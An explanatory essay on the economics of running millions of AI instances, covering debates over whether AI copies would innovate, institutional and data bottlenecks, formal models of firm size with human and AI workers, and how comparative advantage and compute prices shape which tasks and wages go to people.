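Under the state plan, instances would do work that no customer would pay for. A million instances work 24 million hours a day between them, so a country with 150 million tax returns could spend an hour auditing each one and finish within a week. The state could also open hospital records to its instances or shorten trials for new drugs, so in this scenario the owner controls two of the other variables. But without prices, the state could not tell whether another hour of auditing is worth more than another hour on air defence software. Ministries would therefore argue over quotas, and the allocation would partly reflect which minister had more influence.

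A forecaster who knew only the number of instances and their skill could not predict which of these four outcomes would occur. The same model would work on experiments, homework, credit checks or tax audits, depending on the outcome.

### Would the copies ask new questions?

All four cases rest on the assumption that the instances are geniuses. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, instead expects current methods to produce "a country of yes-men on servers" (*The Einstein AI model*, 2025). Wolf had been a straight-A student, but was shocked to find as a doctoral student that he could not invent anything that wasn't already in a book. He thinks language models have the same weakness, because developers test them on very hard questions with known answers and train them to be compliant assistants. In his view, a breakthrough takes someone like Copernicus, who rejected what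 everyone had taught him.

Wolf and Amodei draw different conclusions from the history of the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Biologists had known about this part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a way of editing genes. Amodei sees the delay as evidence that more and smarter researchers would have got there sooner. If he is right, a million copies would shorten such delays. Wolf concludes from the same delay that knowing the facts isn't enough, because someone had to ask what else the system could do. In that case, the copies might all miss the same question, since they all had the same training.

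Part of Wolf's argument has since faced a hard test in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers and the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians had verified it by the next day, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

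Wolf wrote in March 2025 that language models had not generated any new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts, and were mostly filling gaps between things people already knew. That no longer describes what they can do. His point about questions has held up better. Bernhard Riemann posed the Riemann hypothesis in 1859. Mathematicians also wrote the Erdős problems, which AI systems have worked on a good deal. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes how Thomas Bloom, who curates the list, had to work out the most sensible version of the ambiguous ones.

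The mathematician Kit Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, thinks the proof might be mathematics' "Move 37", the AlphaGo move that astonished Go players in 2016. Wolf had dismissed that comparison in advance, writing that Move 37 was an excellent answer to a question set by the rules of Go, and that the real breakthrough would be inventing Go. He also expected AI to produce a more elegant proof than the best mathematicians could, and said he would not count that as a breakthrough either. The Riemann proof is not elegant. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers passed 250,000 pages.

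Answers are also becoming cheap, which makes the choice of questions more important. According to the software developer Simon Willison (2026), OpenAI spent less than $2,000 in August 2026 on each of ten problems that had seen no progress for at least a decade. He noted that OpenAI had not disclosed how many problems it spent that much on without success. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, expects that AI will soon be as creative as the most creative living mathematicians, and probably more so. But *Math after AI* (2026) argues for keeping human curiosity involved, because nobody can predict which directions will prove useful. The mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote in 1940 that nobody had found a warlike use for number theory, which now underlies much of cryptography.

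Wolf's objection is partly about ability and partly about instructions. He says that obedience suits the present aim of building good assistants. An owner with a different aim could tell 1,000 of its million instances to look for errors in the textbooks. Whether they would find the important errors is still an open question. Wolf suggests testing this by taking a discovery made after a model's training ended and seeing whether the model starts asking the questions that led to it.

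### Slow institutions and missing practice

The economist Tyler Cowen accepts that AI will be very capable but doubts that the world will change as fast as Amodei expects. In a 2024 blog post, *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario*, he put more weight than Amodei on human imperfections and on institutional and legal constraints. In a 2026 talk at Google DeepMind, *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, he argued that people will have to rebuild practically every institution they have. The United States took 40 years to distribute electricity well. Cowen thinks AI will take less time than that, but much more than the year or two that some of his acquaintances at Anthropic expect.

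Cowen also expects gathering data for AI systems, along with running experiments, to become one of the largest sectors of the economy. He thinks people will insist on testing drugs on humans even if an AI can simulate the effects. He expects governments and AI companies to clash for years without settling who is in charge, since governments can threaten the companies but can't do without them. On this view, the instances plan and analyse, people collect the data and volunteer as test subjects, and it is never fully settled who instructs the instances.

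The Riemann proof is weak evidence against Cowen, because mathematics has almost none of the bottlenecks he describes. Alpöge posted the proof on a Friday, and the checkers had accepted it by Saturday. No regulator had to approve it, and no company had to reorganise before other mathematicians could rely on it. The comparison with electricity can be criticised because factories had to install new machinery to benefit from electric power, while instances can reach any office with an internet connection. New firms made of copies could skip much of the rebuilding if the law let them hold licences and sign contracts.

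Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, has a more basic doubt, which is that the copies would not be good at most jobs to begin with. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues as follows:

1. Most skills take practice.
2. AI companies have too little data for a model to practise most jobs.
3. Learning more from each example doesn't help, because for most jobs no record of the work exists. There is plenty of writing about how to negotiate or run a company, but learning from it is like learning chess from commentary instead of games.
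4. Simulation doesn't help either. Models inside a data centre cannot tell whether they are improving at a job they have never done, and no simulator knows what millions of customers will want before they have chosen.
5. The data will therefore come only from putting AI to work throughout the economy.

The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Reed's example is SWE-bench, a standard programming test. The software's maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted. An isolated population that improved itself against such tests might only appear to be becoming a population of geniuses.

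Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) replies that Reed's argument applies to today's learning methods, and that the copies would invent better ones. A network trained on chess is poor at Go, but the learning algorithm behind AlphaZero mastered both. If the copies found an algorithm that learns as efficiently as a person does, they would need only about as much experience of each job as a person, and companies could collect that within months. Forethought concedes that data would slow progress, for instance because models that invent new techniques would lack the mass of human-written tutorials and code from which they learned the old ones. But it argues that progress can still speed up if every improvement is delayed by the same proportion. If successive improvements would have taken 12, 9 and 7 months, and each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 13.5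 and 10.5 months, so each is still quicker than the one before.

The disagreement is about how much real-world experience it takes to tell a good learning algorithm from a bad one. Reed thinks it takes a lot. He told Transformer, in *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, that AI research is a set of skills that need practice, such as judging which experiments are worth running. His theory predicts fast progress in mathematics, because mathematics, like programming, consists of text, and Lean reliably checks every attempt. Results in mathematics therefore don't settle the disagreement. Better evidence against him would be a model that trained only inside a data centre and then ran a real business well from the first month.

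If Reed is right, the four specifications are less separate than they appeared. A developer that wanted all its instances for research would first have to rent out many of them to learn the jobs its next model is supposed to do. Hospitals and factories that own records of real work could charge a lot for them.

### What a partial scenario can rule out

Amodei anticipated several of these objections. He rejects both the idea that a country of geniuses would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little. Economists ask how much one more worker or machine adds when other things are scarce, and he proposes asking the same about intelligence. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little from more pilots. He lists five things that could hold the copies back: the speed of the outside world, missing data, problems too chaotic to predict, human constraints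 such as laws and habits, and the laws of physics. He expects the copies to find ways around some of these over time, for example by developing laboratory methods that replace slow experiments on animals.

Amodei's five limits are a good answer to the objection that he forgets the physical world, and they cover much of what Cowen and Reed say about access and law, but less of the rest. The limits affect how fast the copies get results, but they don't determine whose results those are or whether the copies cooperate. Amodei does give the copies a role in biology, where they would design experiments and tell people which ones to run, as the head of a laboratory does with graduate students. He doesn't say which of a million equally qualified copies would run a given laboratory.

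An incomplete scenario can still rule out some outcomes, because some limits hold however the gaps are filled. If a drug trial has to follow its patients for two years, a million instances can't finish it in a week, whether they belong to a company, a state or themselves. No plan can use more than the 24 million working hours they have each day. Where Hanson's wage argument applies, no copy can charge ten times the price of its hardware for long. That argument requires open competition, which exists in the rental business but not in the state plan.

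Kulveit has no quarrel with limited models of this sort, as long as their authors mark clearly where they apply. He objects when people present a narrow model as a forecast. The chances multiply, as they do for Patel's scenario, so a conclusion that rests on ten assumptions with a 60% chance each has only a 0.6% chance of holding. That calculation is harsh, since it treats the assumptions as independent and all ten as decisive. With only two decisive ones the chance would be 36%. So it helps to find out which of the missing variables a given conclusion really depends on, and a reader can do that by putting these questions to a scenario and changing the answers one at a time:

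- Who owns the instances, and who gives them their instructions?
- Do they share a goal, or do some of them work against others?
- What does an instance still remember tomorrow, and who else can read it?
- What does an hour of its time cost, and what else could the hardware be doing?
- Who wants the output, and how do they pay for it?
- Which laboratories, machines and data can the instances use, and how long is the queue?
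- What does the law reserve for people, and can an instance own property or sign a contract?

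## Economic models of firm size when workers can be copied

Patel expects automated firms to grow much larger than today's, while Hanson doubts that very large groups of copies would work well together. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) use equations to examine this disagreement in *Organizing Intelligence*, a paper from Google DeepMind. They ask how many workers belong in one firm when some are people and the rest are copies of one AI model. To get an answer, they assume that all copies are identical, each rents for the same fixed price, firms compete freely, and human customers buy the output.

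### Why human firms stop growing

Their model starts from a question Coase (1937) asked in *The Nature of the Firm*: if managing work inside a firm saves the trouble of making contracts, why doesn't one big firm do everything? He answered that each extra task may cost more to manage than the last, and that a manager with too much to oversee puts people and materials to the wrong uses. He also thought large firms might have to pay more for what they need, for instance because some people would rather run a small business than head a department in a big one. Copies presumably have no such preference, but the limits on management could apply to them too.

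Coase expected a firm's costs to rise faster when its activities were far apart or dissimilar, or when prices changed often. Inventions such as the telephone make distance less of a problem, which allows larger firms unless they cut the cost of outside contracts even more.

Becker and Murphy (1994) give a formula for the trade-off between specialisation and coordination costs in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, which first appeared in 1992. They assume that workers start out identical and become different only by specialising, which describes copies better than people. A team of n members splits a job into n equal parts. As the team grows, each member gets better at a narrower part, but the cost of coordinating the team also rises. The best team size is the one at which the gain from another member equals the added coordination cost.

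Suppose each member of a team of n workers produces 10√n and loses n to coordination. Members keep the most in a team of 25, where each produces 50 and keeps 25. If the coordination cost halves, the best size rises to 100, and each member keeps 50. With no coordination cost, everyone in the market would join one team. Becker and Murphy use paediatricians as an example of how coordination costs limit specialisation. Most paediatricians don't specialise in a single disease, because parents often don't know what is wrong with their child and would have to visit several specialists.

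Copying also reduces the gains from specialising. A surgeon gets better by operating, so it makes sense for one person to do all the surgery. If a developer can train the skill once and copy it to every instance, there is less reason to divide work so that each worker gets more practice at one task. But an instance still saves time if it has already read the documents for a task.

Luis Garicano's model of 2000 explains why firms have layers. As *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) summarizes it, workers solve the common problems and refer the harder ones to people who know more. The number of layers depends on how hard it is to acquire knowledge and to pass a problem upwards. Copies of one model all start with the same knowledge, so differences in knowledge would give them no reason to refer problems to each other. A firm would still have layers if it used a small, cheap model for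 routine problems and a large, expensive one for the rest.

### Competence and coordination

Imas and colleagues divide an agent's abilities into competence and coordination. Competence is skill in particular domains, such as coding or writing, and it raises a firm's output per worker by the same proportion at every size. Coordination is whatever helps agents work together, including easy communication, an understanding of shared norms and few conflicts of interest. Coordination determines how output per worker changes as the firm grows.

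They illustrate this with a formula that they admit is a little ad hoc. For a firm of m workers, counting both people and copies:

output per worker = L × e^(φm/(1+m)) × (1+m)^y × 1/(1+m), with φ = 7/4

- L is the firm's competence. It is the harmonic mean of the workers' average skills in coding and writing, so it stays low if either average is low.
- e^(φm/(1+m)) is the gain from dividing the work more finely. It is about 2.4 for one worker and 4.5 for six, and it levels off just below 5.8.
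- (1+m)^y is what each worker gains by building on what colleagues have done. The exponent y, which the paper writes as y*, is the average coordination of everyone in the firm.
- 1/(1+m) is the loss from splitting attention among more colleagues.

To find the best size, take the logarithm of output per worker and see how it changes as the firm grows slightly. Finer division of work adds φ/(1+m)², while the strain on attention, after what colleagues contribute, subtracts (1−y)/(1+m). The gain starts out larger but fades faster as m rises. It equals the loss when 1+m = φ/(1−y), which gives the best size:

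m* = φ/(1 − y) − 1

The best firm size does not depend on competence, because doubling everyone's skills doubles output at every size. With coordination of 0.75, the best size is 1.75/0.25 − 1, or six workers. The table also shows output per worker at the best size.

| Average coordination | Best firm size | Output per worker, as a multiple of competence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 2.8 |
| 0.97 | about 57 | 4.9 |
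| 0.99 | 174 | 5.4 |
| 1 | none, larger is always better | approaches 5.8 |
| above 1 | none, larger is always better | grows without limit |

Above 1, a worker gains more from each additional colleague than they lose in attention to that colleague, however large the firm already is, so output per worker never peaks. Imas and colleagues call such an AI "supercooperative". They think human firms stay below 1 because people have limited attention, can't put everything they know into words, and have their own careers to consider. Copies of one model might escape these limits, since they can hand over their complete working state and pursue the same objective, but experiments are needed to find out whether they ever will.

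When coordination is near 1, small changes in it greatly change the firm size the formula gives. A measurement error of 0.02 can change the result from 57 workers to 174, although the larger firm gets only 9% more from each worker. Even when output per copy can grow without limit, it can grow extremely slowly. At a coordination of 1.05, a firm that is already large has to become about a million times larger to double its output per copy. A single firm running all 170 million instances in Epoch AI's estimate would get only about 2.6 times as much output from each as it would at a coordination of exactly 1.

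### Six coders, six writers and two coordinators

The paper's worked example has 14 people: six coders, six writers and two coordinators. Each coder has a skill of 9 in coding and 1 in writing, each writer has the reverse, and all twelve have coordination of 0.75. The coordinators have a skill of 1 in both tasks but coordination of 0.97. Output sells for 0.30 a unit, and anyone can earn 0.25 by staying out of these firms.

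A coder working alone has a competence of only 1.8, the harmonic mean of 9 for coding and 1 for writing, because the low writing score pulls the mean down. Each coder produces 3.6 units alone, or 5.0 in a firm of six. Twelve coders would form two firms of six, since one firm of twelve would produce slightly less than the two combined.

A team of three coders and three writers has an average skill of 5 in both coding and writing, and therefore a competence of 5. Each member produces 13.8 units, and a coder's wage rises from 1.49 to 4.13 even though the coder gets no better at coding. Imas and colleagues call this "mosaic intelligence".

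A mixed team can therefore outproduce a team of identical workers who are each more capable than any of its members. An AI with a skill of 4 in both tasks and the same coordination as the specialists has more than double the competence of any human working alone, but a firm of six copies produces only 11.0 units per copy. The human team produces 25% more per member, so it stays competitive at any wage up to 1.25 times the rent of a copy.

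The coordinators are the least productive people in the economy when they work alone, so a test of individual skill would rank them last. Adding one to a team of six specialists slightly lowers the team's average skills, but raises its average coordination to 0.78 and its best size to seven. Two such teams produce 182 units, compared with 165 for the same twelve specialists without coordinators, and each coordinator earns 2.41.

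### Four kinds of AI

Imas and colleagues next let firms rent any number of AI copies at a price of 1 each. Firms can sell in a deep market, which has room for any number of firms, or in a niche market, where the selling price starts at 0.30 and falls to zero at 200 units. The results depend on which of the AI's abilities has improved. Minimal AGI matches the average person who works alone. Supercompetent AI has better task skills than anyone, supercooperative AI has coordination above 1, and ASI (artificial superintelligence) has both.

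| | No AI | Minimal AGI | Supercompetent AI | Supercooperative AI | ASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI skill in each task | – | 1.69 | 12 | 1.69 | 12 |
| AI coordination | – | 0.78 | 0.78 | 1.60 | 1.05 |
| AI firms in the deep market | – | many, of 7 copies | many, of 7 copies | one giant | one giant |
| Specialists with jobs | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Specialist's wage | 4.15 | 2.90 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
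| Coordinators with jobs | 2 | 2 | 2 | about 1 | 0 |
| Coordinator's wage | 2.41 | 1.30 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A copy of minimal AGI produces 4.9 units, far fewer than a member of a human team does. But firms can keep adding copies until the price in the deep market falls from 0.30 to the AI's cost of 0.20. Everyone keeps a job but earns less, because their output sells for a third less. About seven of the specialists spread among the AI firms, which can use their stronger skills.

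Supercompetent AI copies each produce 35 units and still work in firms of seven. These firms now lack coordination, so a human coordinator earns more than a specialist by making highly productive copies work together better. The specialists move to the niche market, where buyers want at most 200 units and an AI firm of the best size would make about 247. The size limit protects the specialists very little, since it raises their price by less than 1%.

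Supercooperative AI has only modest skills, but in the deep market one enormous firm of its copies can outcompete everyone else. The niche market is too small for a firm that large, so human and mixed firms survive there. One of the two human coordinators loses her job because the AI coordinates better than she does. In a related version of the model, firm size jumps when coordination reaches a threshold, then later falls as coordination improves further, because fewer copies can produce everything customers want.

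With ASI, the twelve specialists still have jobs, but their wage of 0.27 is barely more than the 0.25 they would get by staying at home. If staying at home were worth 0.30, they would all stop working. Imas and colleagues say this case describes ASI only near its threshold, and they do not work out what happens to jobs if ASI keeps improving.

The paper measures wages in rentals of an AI copy, which makes them look worse than they are. Before AI, a specialist's wage of 4.15 bought 13.8 units of output. With ASI, the wage is 0.27, but it still buys about 13.8 units of the niche market's output because the price has fallen in the same proportion. The specialist can afford less only of computing and of anything else that hasn't become cheaper, which might include land and electricity.

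Present models are probably well below 1. Imas and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.48 to 0.68, which in their formula would give a best team size of two to four copies. They made up the human figure of 0.75, though, so we can't use these numbers to judge whether people or models coordinate better.

### Gradual and sudden job losses

Improving AI can push people out of work in two ways. Imas and colleagues show both by raising the value of staying out of work from 0.25 to 1.

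Suppose the AI's coordination is fixed at 0.96 while its task skills slowly improve. A mixed firm in the niche market employs 4.58 specialists when the AI's skill is 3, 2.39 when it is 3.15, and none when it is near 3.30 (the model allows fractions of workers and firms). The firm replaces its specialists gradually, and their wages stay at 1 throughout.

If the AI's skill is held at 4 while its coordination improves from 0.80, all twelve specialists keep their jobs until coordination reaches about 0.852. At that point AI-only firms can produce more cheaply than human firms can at a wage of 1, and employment drops from twelve to zero. Employment figures give no warning of this drop, but wages give some, since they fall from 1.14 to 1 beforehand.

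How AI displaces people depends on whether a firm gains from mixing the two. If people are better at coding and AI is better at writing, a mixed firm does better than the average of a human firm and an AI firm, so people leave gradually. If people and AI are equally skilled at tasks but people coordinate better, the two do best in separate firms. Good coordination is worth more in a larger firm, so people gain most by working with others who coordinate well, and human firms survive or fail as a whole.

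An economy can also shift from one pattern to the other. In an example from the paper, the gains from mixing disappear as AI coordination improves, so unemployment could rise slowly for a while and then jump.

Reorganisation can reverse the direction of a wage change. In another example, improving AI first makes firms larger, which raises the value of human coordination and the pay of human coordinators. Their wages fall only once the AI improves further. If the firms had kept the same staff and size, those wages would have fallen from the start. An economist who estimates AI's effect on jobs while holding today's firms fixed could therefore predict a pay cut when pay would at first rise.

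### A few firms in many industries

The models so far assume that each firm makes only one product. *An Economy of AI Agents*, which Koh wrote with the economist and legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, also considers firms that expand into new industries. Hadfield and Koh think the obstacles to endless growth seem to come from human nature. People communicate slowly, know more than they can tell each other, and mostly dislike work, so somebody has to supervise them. Developers could in principle design AI agents without these traits.

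A firm might grow within its own industry because its AI agents learn from their work. Each job produces data that can improve the agents, and the firm can copy the improvement to all of them. Firms with human workers also pass on experience, but much more slowly. The firm with the most work would collect the most data and could pull further ahead of its competitors.

Expansion into other industries depends on how much it costs to keep different capabilities in one firm. Hadfield and Koh draw on a 2023 model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which firms can merge their capabilities or split them up. As AI makes it cheaper to keep many capabilities together and different markets come to need similar ones, the economy changes suddenly from many specialised firms to a few that operate in almost every market.

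A simplified example shows why the change can be sudden. Suppose ten firms have one capability each, and any two capabilities together open up a market worth $10 million a year, as maps and payments might. No merger is worthwhile if coordinating each pair costs $11 million a year, but all of them are if the cost falls to $9 million. A firm with all ten capabilities would then have 45 pairs and gain $1 million a year from each, so a modest fall in costs turns ten specialists into one conglomerate. In reality, some pairs are worth far more than others, so firms would merge in stages.

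Hadfield and Koh add that a large firm need not have market power, and that market power need not harm consumers. The giant firm in *Organizing Intelligence* just breaks even, because any outsider may offer to replace the whole industry on better terms. That assumption is optimistic for an industry of AI copies, because a challenger would need an equally good model and perhaps millions of chips before it could make a credible offer.

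### How much depends on the assumptions

Imas and colleagues allow only one type of machine, which favours people. If a developer tuned half the copies to code like the human coders and the other half to write, each copy would produce 14.7 units instead of 4.9 at a coordination of 0.78, more than a member of any of the human teams produces. Mosaic intelligence would then no longer be a human advantage, and Patel's firm would have it from the start because its copies are specialised.

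Averaging the skills has the opposite effect, because it treats everyone as if they spent equal time on every task. Coders then spend half their day writing, which they do badly, so an AI with the same coordination needs a skill of only 5 in both tasks to match the human team. It would need 9 if coders only coded and writers only wrote. Imas and colleagues also analyse a version in which workers divide their time sensibly like this, but the 14-person economy uses the averages.

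The fixed price of computing matters most for wages. Minimal AGI can undercut human teams only while a copy rents for less than 1.48, because above that its output costs more than the 0.30 buyers will pay. If chips were scarce, firms would bid the rent up to about 1.48. The price of output would stay at 0.30, and the 14 people together would earn at least as much as before AI. Chip owners would collect the increase in rent. Scarce chips would also limit the giant firm, which needs a practically unlimited number of copies.

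A single number for coordination is hard to defend, because coordination depends on the task. A thousand instances can test a thousand drug candidates with little communication, but they would interfere with each other's work if they wrote one novel together. The number for the same model might therefore be above 1 in one industry and far below it in another. The number also leaves out shared mistakes. *An Economy of AI Agents* warns that copies may all make the same error, so their errors don't cancel out, and a larger firm of copies would then repeat the error more often.

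The result that competence leaves the best size unchanged also depends on the form of the equation. In Becker and Murphy's model, knowledge makes teams larger. If everyone in the team of 25 became twice as productive while coordination costs stayed the same, the best team would have 100 members. In the formula of Imas and colleagues, coordination instead takes away a share of output, so the loss grows with the workers' skills. That seems right for time spent in meetings, since a better worker gives up more output per hour, but wrong for something like the price of sending a message, which is the same however clever the sender is. Smarter copies might therefore lead to larger firms even if they became no better at working together.

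The model describes a firm by averages across its workers, and its coordinators raise one of those averages without giving orders. Because nobody is in charge, the model misses bottlenecks. If a person with coordination of 0.75 replaces one copy in a firm of 174 copies, all with coordination of 0.99, the best size falls only to about 153. But if that person has to approve every decision, the firm can do no more than she has time to review. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* comes closer to this problem by assigning people and AI to levels of a hierarchy, with costs that differ by level, but it doesn't explain how competition between firms would produce those differences.

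The models also leave out contracts between firms. *The Headless Firm* (2026) argues that AI will make both these contracts and internal management cheaper, and that the effect on firm size depends on how quickly knowledge in a field goes out of date. Where this happens quickly, as in medicine, law or software engineering, a firm has to keep rewriting its internal systems, which is disproportionately expensive for a large firm because it has more old systems that depend on each other. Such a firm may do better to hire specialised AI agents from outside, which it can replace immediately if they perform badly. Firms would then split into large and small ones instead of all growing or all shrinking. The argument is weaker if the large firm is itself made of copies, because they could do the rewriting cheaply and would have no careers to protect.

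Imas and colleagues stress that their results are scenarios, not forecasts. They propose two measurements that would make the model easier to test: how output grows with the number of identical copies when each has a fixed amount of computing, and how large firms are when both staff and rented computing are counted. Existing figures usually count only staff. They cite research showing that startups built around AI employ 25% fewer people than comparable firms, and read this as a sign that firms are getting smaller. But by the model's definition, a startup with 15 people and 200 AI instances has 215 workers, and would be much larger than a rival with 20 people and no AI.

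## Economic models of which tasks go to AI and which to people

Economists who ask which tasks AI copies would take over mostly start with the price of computing. If every hour of a copy's time has another use, its owner will first use it where an hour adds the most value. People will keep the tasks in which they save the most computing per dollar of pay. If there are so many copies that some stand idle, people will keep a task only when they do it better than a copy, or when the customer or the law requires a person.

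### Sharing out tasks when compute is scarce

Suppose there are two tasks, translation and engineering, and AI is better at both. In an hour, one instance translates as much as two people and does as much engineering as ten. Customers pay $40 for what a person translates in an hour, and an instance's hour of engineering is worth $200. (All these numbers are invented.)

An instance would bring in $200 an hour from engineering or $80 from translation, while a person would bring in $20 from engineering or $40 from translation. So the instances do the engineering and the people translate. Paying a person $40 for an hour of translation frees half an hour of an instance's time, which is worth $100 in engineering, or $2.50 of computing time per dollar of pay. At the same pay, a human engineer would free only a tenth of an hour, worth $20, or 50 cents per dollar.

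As chips become more plentiful, each extra instance-hour goes to a less valuable engineering project, because the owners have already assigned instances to the best ones. Once an extra hour of engineering is worth less than $80, the owners earn more by putting some instances on translation too. An instance can do an hour of a translator's work in half an hour, so from then on nobody will pay a translator more per hour than half the price of an instance-hour.

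| Value of one more instance-hour | Who translates | Translator's hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | people | $40 |
| $80 | people, but instances would now cost the same | $40 |
| $30 | both | $15 |
| $10 | both | $5 |
| $2 | both | $1 |

If $15 an hour is a living wage, translators stop earning one when an instance-hour costs less than $30. Comparative advantage still holds below that price. Even when an instance-hour costs $2, a person saves the most computing by translating, and anyone willing to do it for $1 an hour can find work. The forum post *on comparative advantage and agi* makes the same point, that the principle determines who should do which task but not what anyone earns.

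Pay could fall through this range quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023. At that rate, an instance-hour would fall from $80 to $30 in under five months, though growing demand would slow the decline in its market price.

Zhu (2026), in *Who Prices Cognitive Labor in the Age of Agents?*, gives a general formula for the ceiling on pay:

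wage ≤ λ × k × r

Here λ is the number of AI hours that one human hour replaces (a half for the translator), k is the number of chip-hours needed to run the AI for an hour, and r is the hourly rent of a chip. With one Nvidia H100 chip per AI worker, a rent of $2 and equal productivity, the ceiling is $2 an hour. Zhu's other combinations give ceilings from 5 cents, for a small model on a simple task, to $10. The paper's example of an exposed worker is a junior paralegal who reviews contracts, but employers still pay paralegals far more than the ceiling. Either AI can't yet do everything a paralegal does in an hour, or law firms are slow to switch.

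AI might not replace the whole hour, partly because somebody has to check its work. In *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026), a firm gives a task to AI only if the computing and the human review together cost no more than a human worker. Suppose a person needs 15 minutes to check a translation that would take a human an hour to produce. At $40 an hour the check costs $10, so instances start translating only when the price of an instance-hour falls to $60, instead of $80 without the check. Below $60, a translator's hourly wage is two thirds of the price of an instance-hour instead of half, and it remains a living wage until that price drops below $22.50.

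Other features of real work favour the AI. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) shows that the cheapest arrangement can give AI a step at which people have a comparative advantage, however large, because AI does the steps before and after it. If AI instances extract the text of a manual and lay out the finished pages, bringing in a person to translate it in between may cost more in handovers than it saves. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that pay will fall towards the cost of compute wherever people can measure the result, however much skill the work takes. Work that nobody can yet measure keeps its higher pay only until someone finds a way to measure it.

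### Will an hour of compute stay valuable?

The translators did well as long as AI instances had much more valuable work to do. Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a 2024 blog post that its author reposted with clarifications in 2026, argues that this could last indefinitely. In its example, an AI doctor's appointment is worth $1,000 and a human doctor's is worth $200, but the computing needed for the AI appointment could instead produce $2,000 worth of electrical engineering, so the human keeps the patients. More chips would not change this, according to the post, because a richer society wants more of everything and so bids up the price of the best uses of AI.

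The argument depends on a limit that applies to AI but not to people. Computing power is such a limit, but energy and land are not, since people need them too. Noahpinion gives the example of horses, which kept their comparative advantage in pulling things but lost their stables when city land became more valuable for other uses. The post therefore supports some limits on data centres' use of energy and land.

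Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025) is more pessimistic about land. Suppose the economy's output depends on labour, machines and a fixed amount of land, and land accounts for a fifth of income. If AI multiplies the supply of labour a hundredfold and the supply of machines grows by the same factor, output rises only about 40 times, and pay per worker falls by 60%. Technology would have to make the economy about 2.5 times as productive to keep wages level. The article predicts that technology will keep wages up for a while, but not forever, because innovation has physical limits. It puts the chance of wages below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. People could still live well on dividends or welfare payments.

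Much of this disagreement is about what one more hour of computing is worth. Noahpinion is probably right that AI's total output would be enormous, but a translator's pay depends on the value of the least valuable job still assigned to an AI instance. The translator keeps earning $40 an hour if new uses worth more than $80 an hour appear as fast as new chips, but if they appear more slowly, the translator's pay can fall even as total wealth grows.

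### Restrepo's model of growth

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out where this process ends under two assumptions. AI can do every kind of valuable work if it has enough compute, and the supply of compute grows without limit. Restrepo counts the energy and machinery for physical work as part of compute, and divides work into two kinds:

- Bottleneck work is essential to growth. Output can't keep growing unless this work also grows or becomes ever more valuable. Restrepo's possible examples include producing energy, logistics, science and national security.
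- Supplementary work can stay at the same level while the economy grows around it, without its price rising excessively. Examples might be crafts, hospitality, judging court cases and, Restrepo suggests, academic economics.

The model's first result is that AI eventually does some of every kind of bottleneck work. If only people did one of these essential jobs, its output would stay fixed while everything else grew, and its price would rise until the job was worth spending compute on. This result is compatible with comparative advantage, because Ricardo's original trade theory doesn't require both sides to specialise. A very large country that trades with a small one may make both goods itself, and the large country's costs then set the prices.

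A small version of the model shows the effect on wages. An economy needs design, which computers do, and repairs, which 100 people do. Its output is the square root of the product of the two amounts. One unit of compute produces one unit of design, and replacing one repair worker would take four units.

| Units of compute | Output if only people can do repairs | Wage | Output if AI can also do repairs | Wage |
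|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.50 | 100 | 0.50 |
| 400 | 200 | 1 | 200 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 5 | 2,600 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 50 | 250,100 | 1 |

With only 100 units of compute, nobody would use AI for repairs even if they could, because the four units needed to replace a worker are worth 2, while the worker costs 0.50. At 400 units, the worker and the compute cost the same. Beyond that, the wage stays at 1 however rich the economy becomes, because employers can always use four units of compute instead of a worker.

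As long as only people can do repairs, compute and labour multiply each other's effect, so more compute makes every worker more valuable. Once AI does repairs too, their contributions are added instead, and output is 0.25 × (compute + 4 × workers). Each worker then adds as much as four units of compute, and growth depends on how fast compute grows. The workers' share of income falls from half to 4% at 10,000 units of compute and to 0.04% at a million. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs at most 10^18 operations per second and that computing capacity might one day reach 10^54, so the share could become very small.

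People who do supplementary work, such as singers or judges, also can't earn more than the cost of the compute that could replace them. If they did, someone would replace them. Where people still do such work, it is because enough of them already do it for less.

The timing of automation affects workers' wages. If engineers learn early how to automate repairs and compute is the limit, the repair wage climbs to 1 and stays there. If they learn only when the economy has 10,000 units, repair workers will already be earning 5, and their wage will drop to 1 at once. Restrepo expects the second kind of transition to be jagged and very unequal, because workers whose jobs nobody can automate yet would earn large temporary premiums.

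Restrepo also argues that total wages can't end up lower than before AI, because workers could otherwise form a zone without AI and produce what they used to. This argument covers total wages, not the pay of each trade, and it compares the outcome with an economy that has no compute at all, so it doesn't rule out the repair workers' fall from 5 to 1. A separate zone would also have to compete for land and energy. Restrepo replies that AI would help expand the supply of both, and that people would collect the higher rents because they own the land, but those rents would do little for people who own none.

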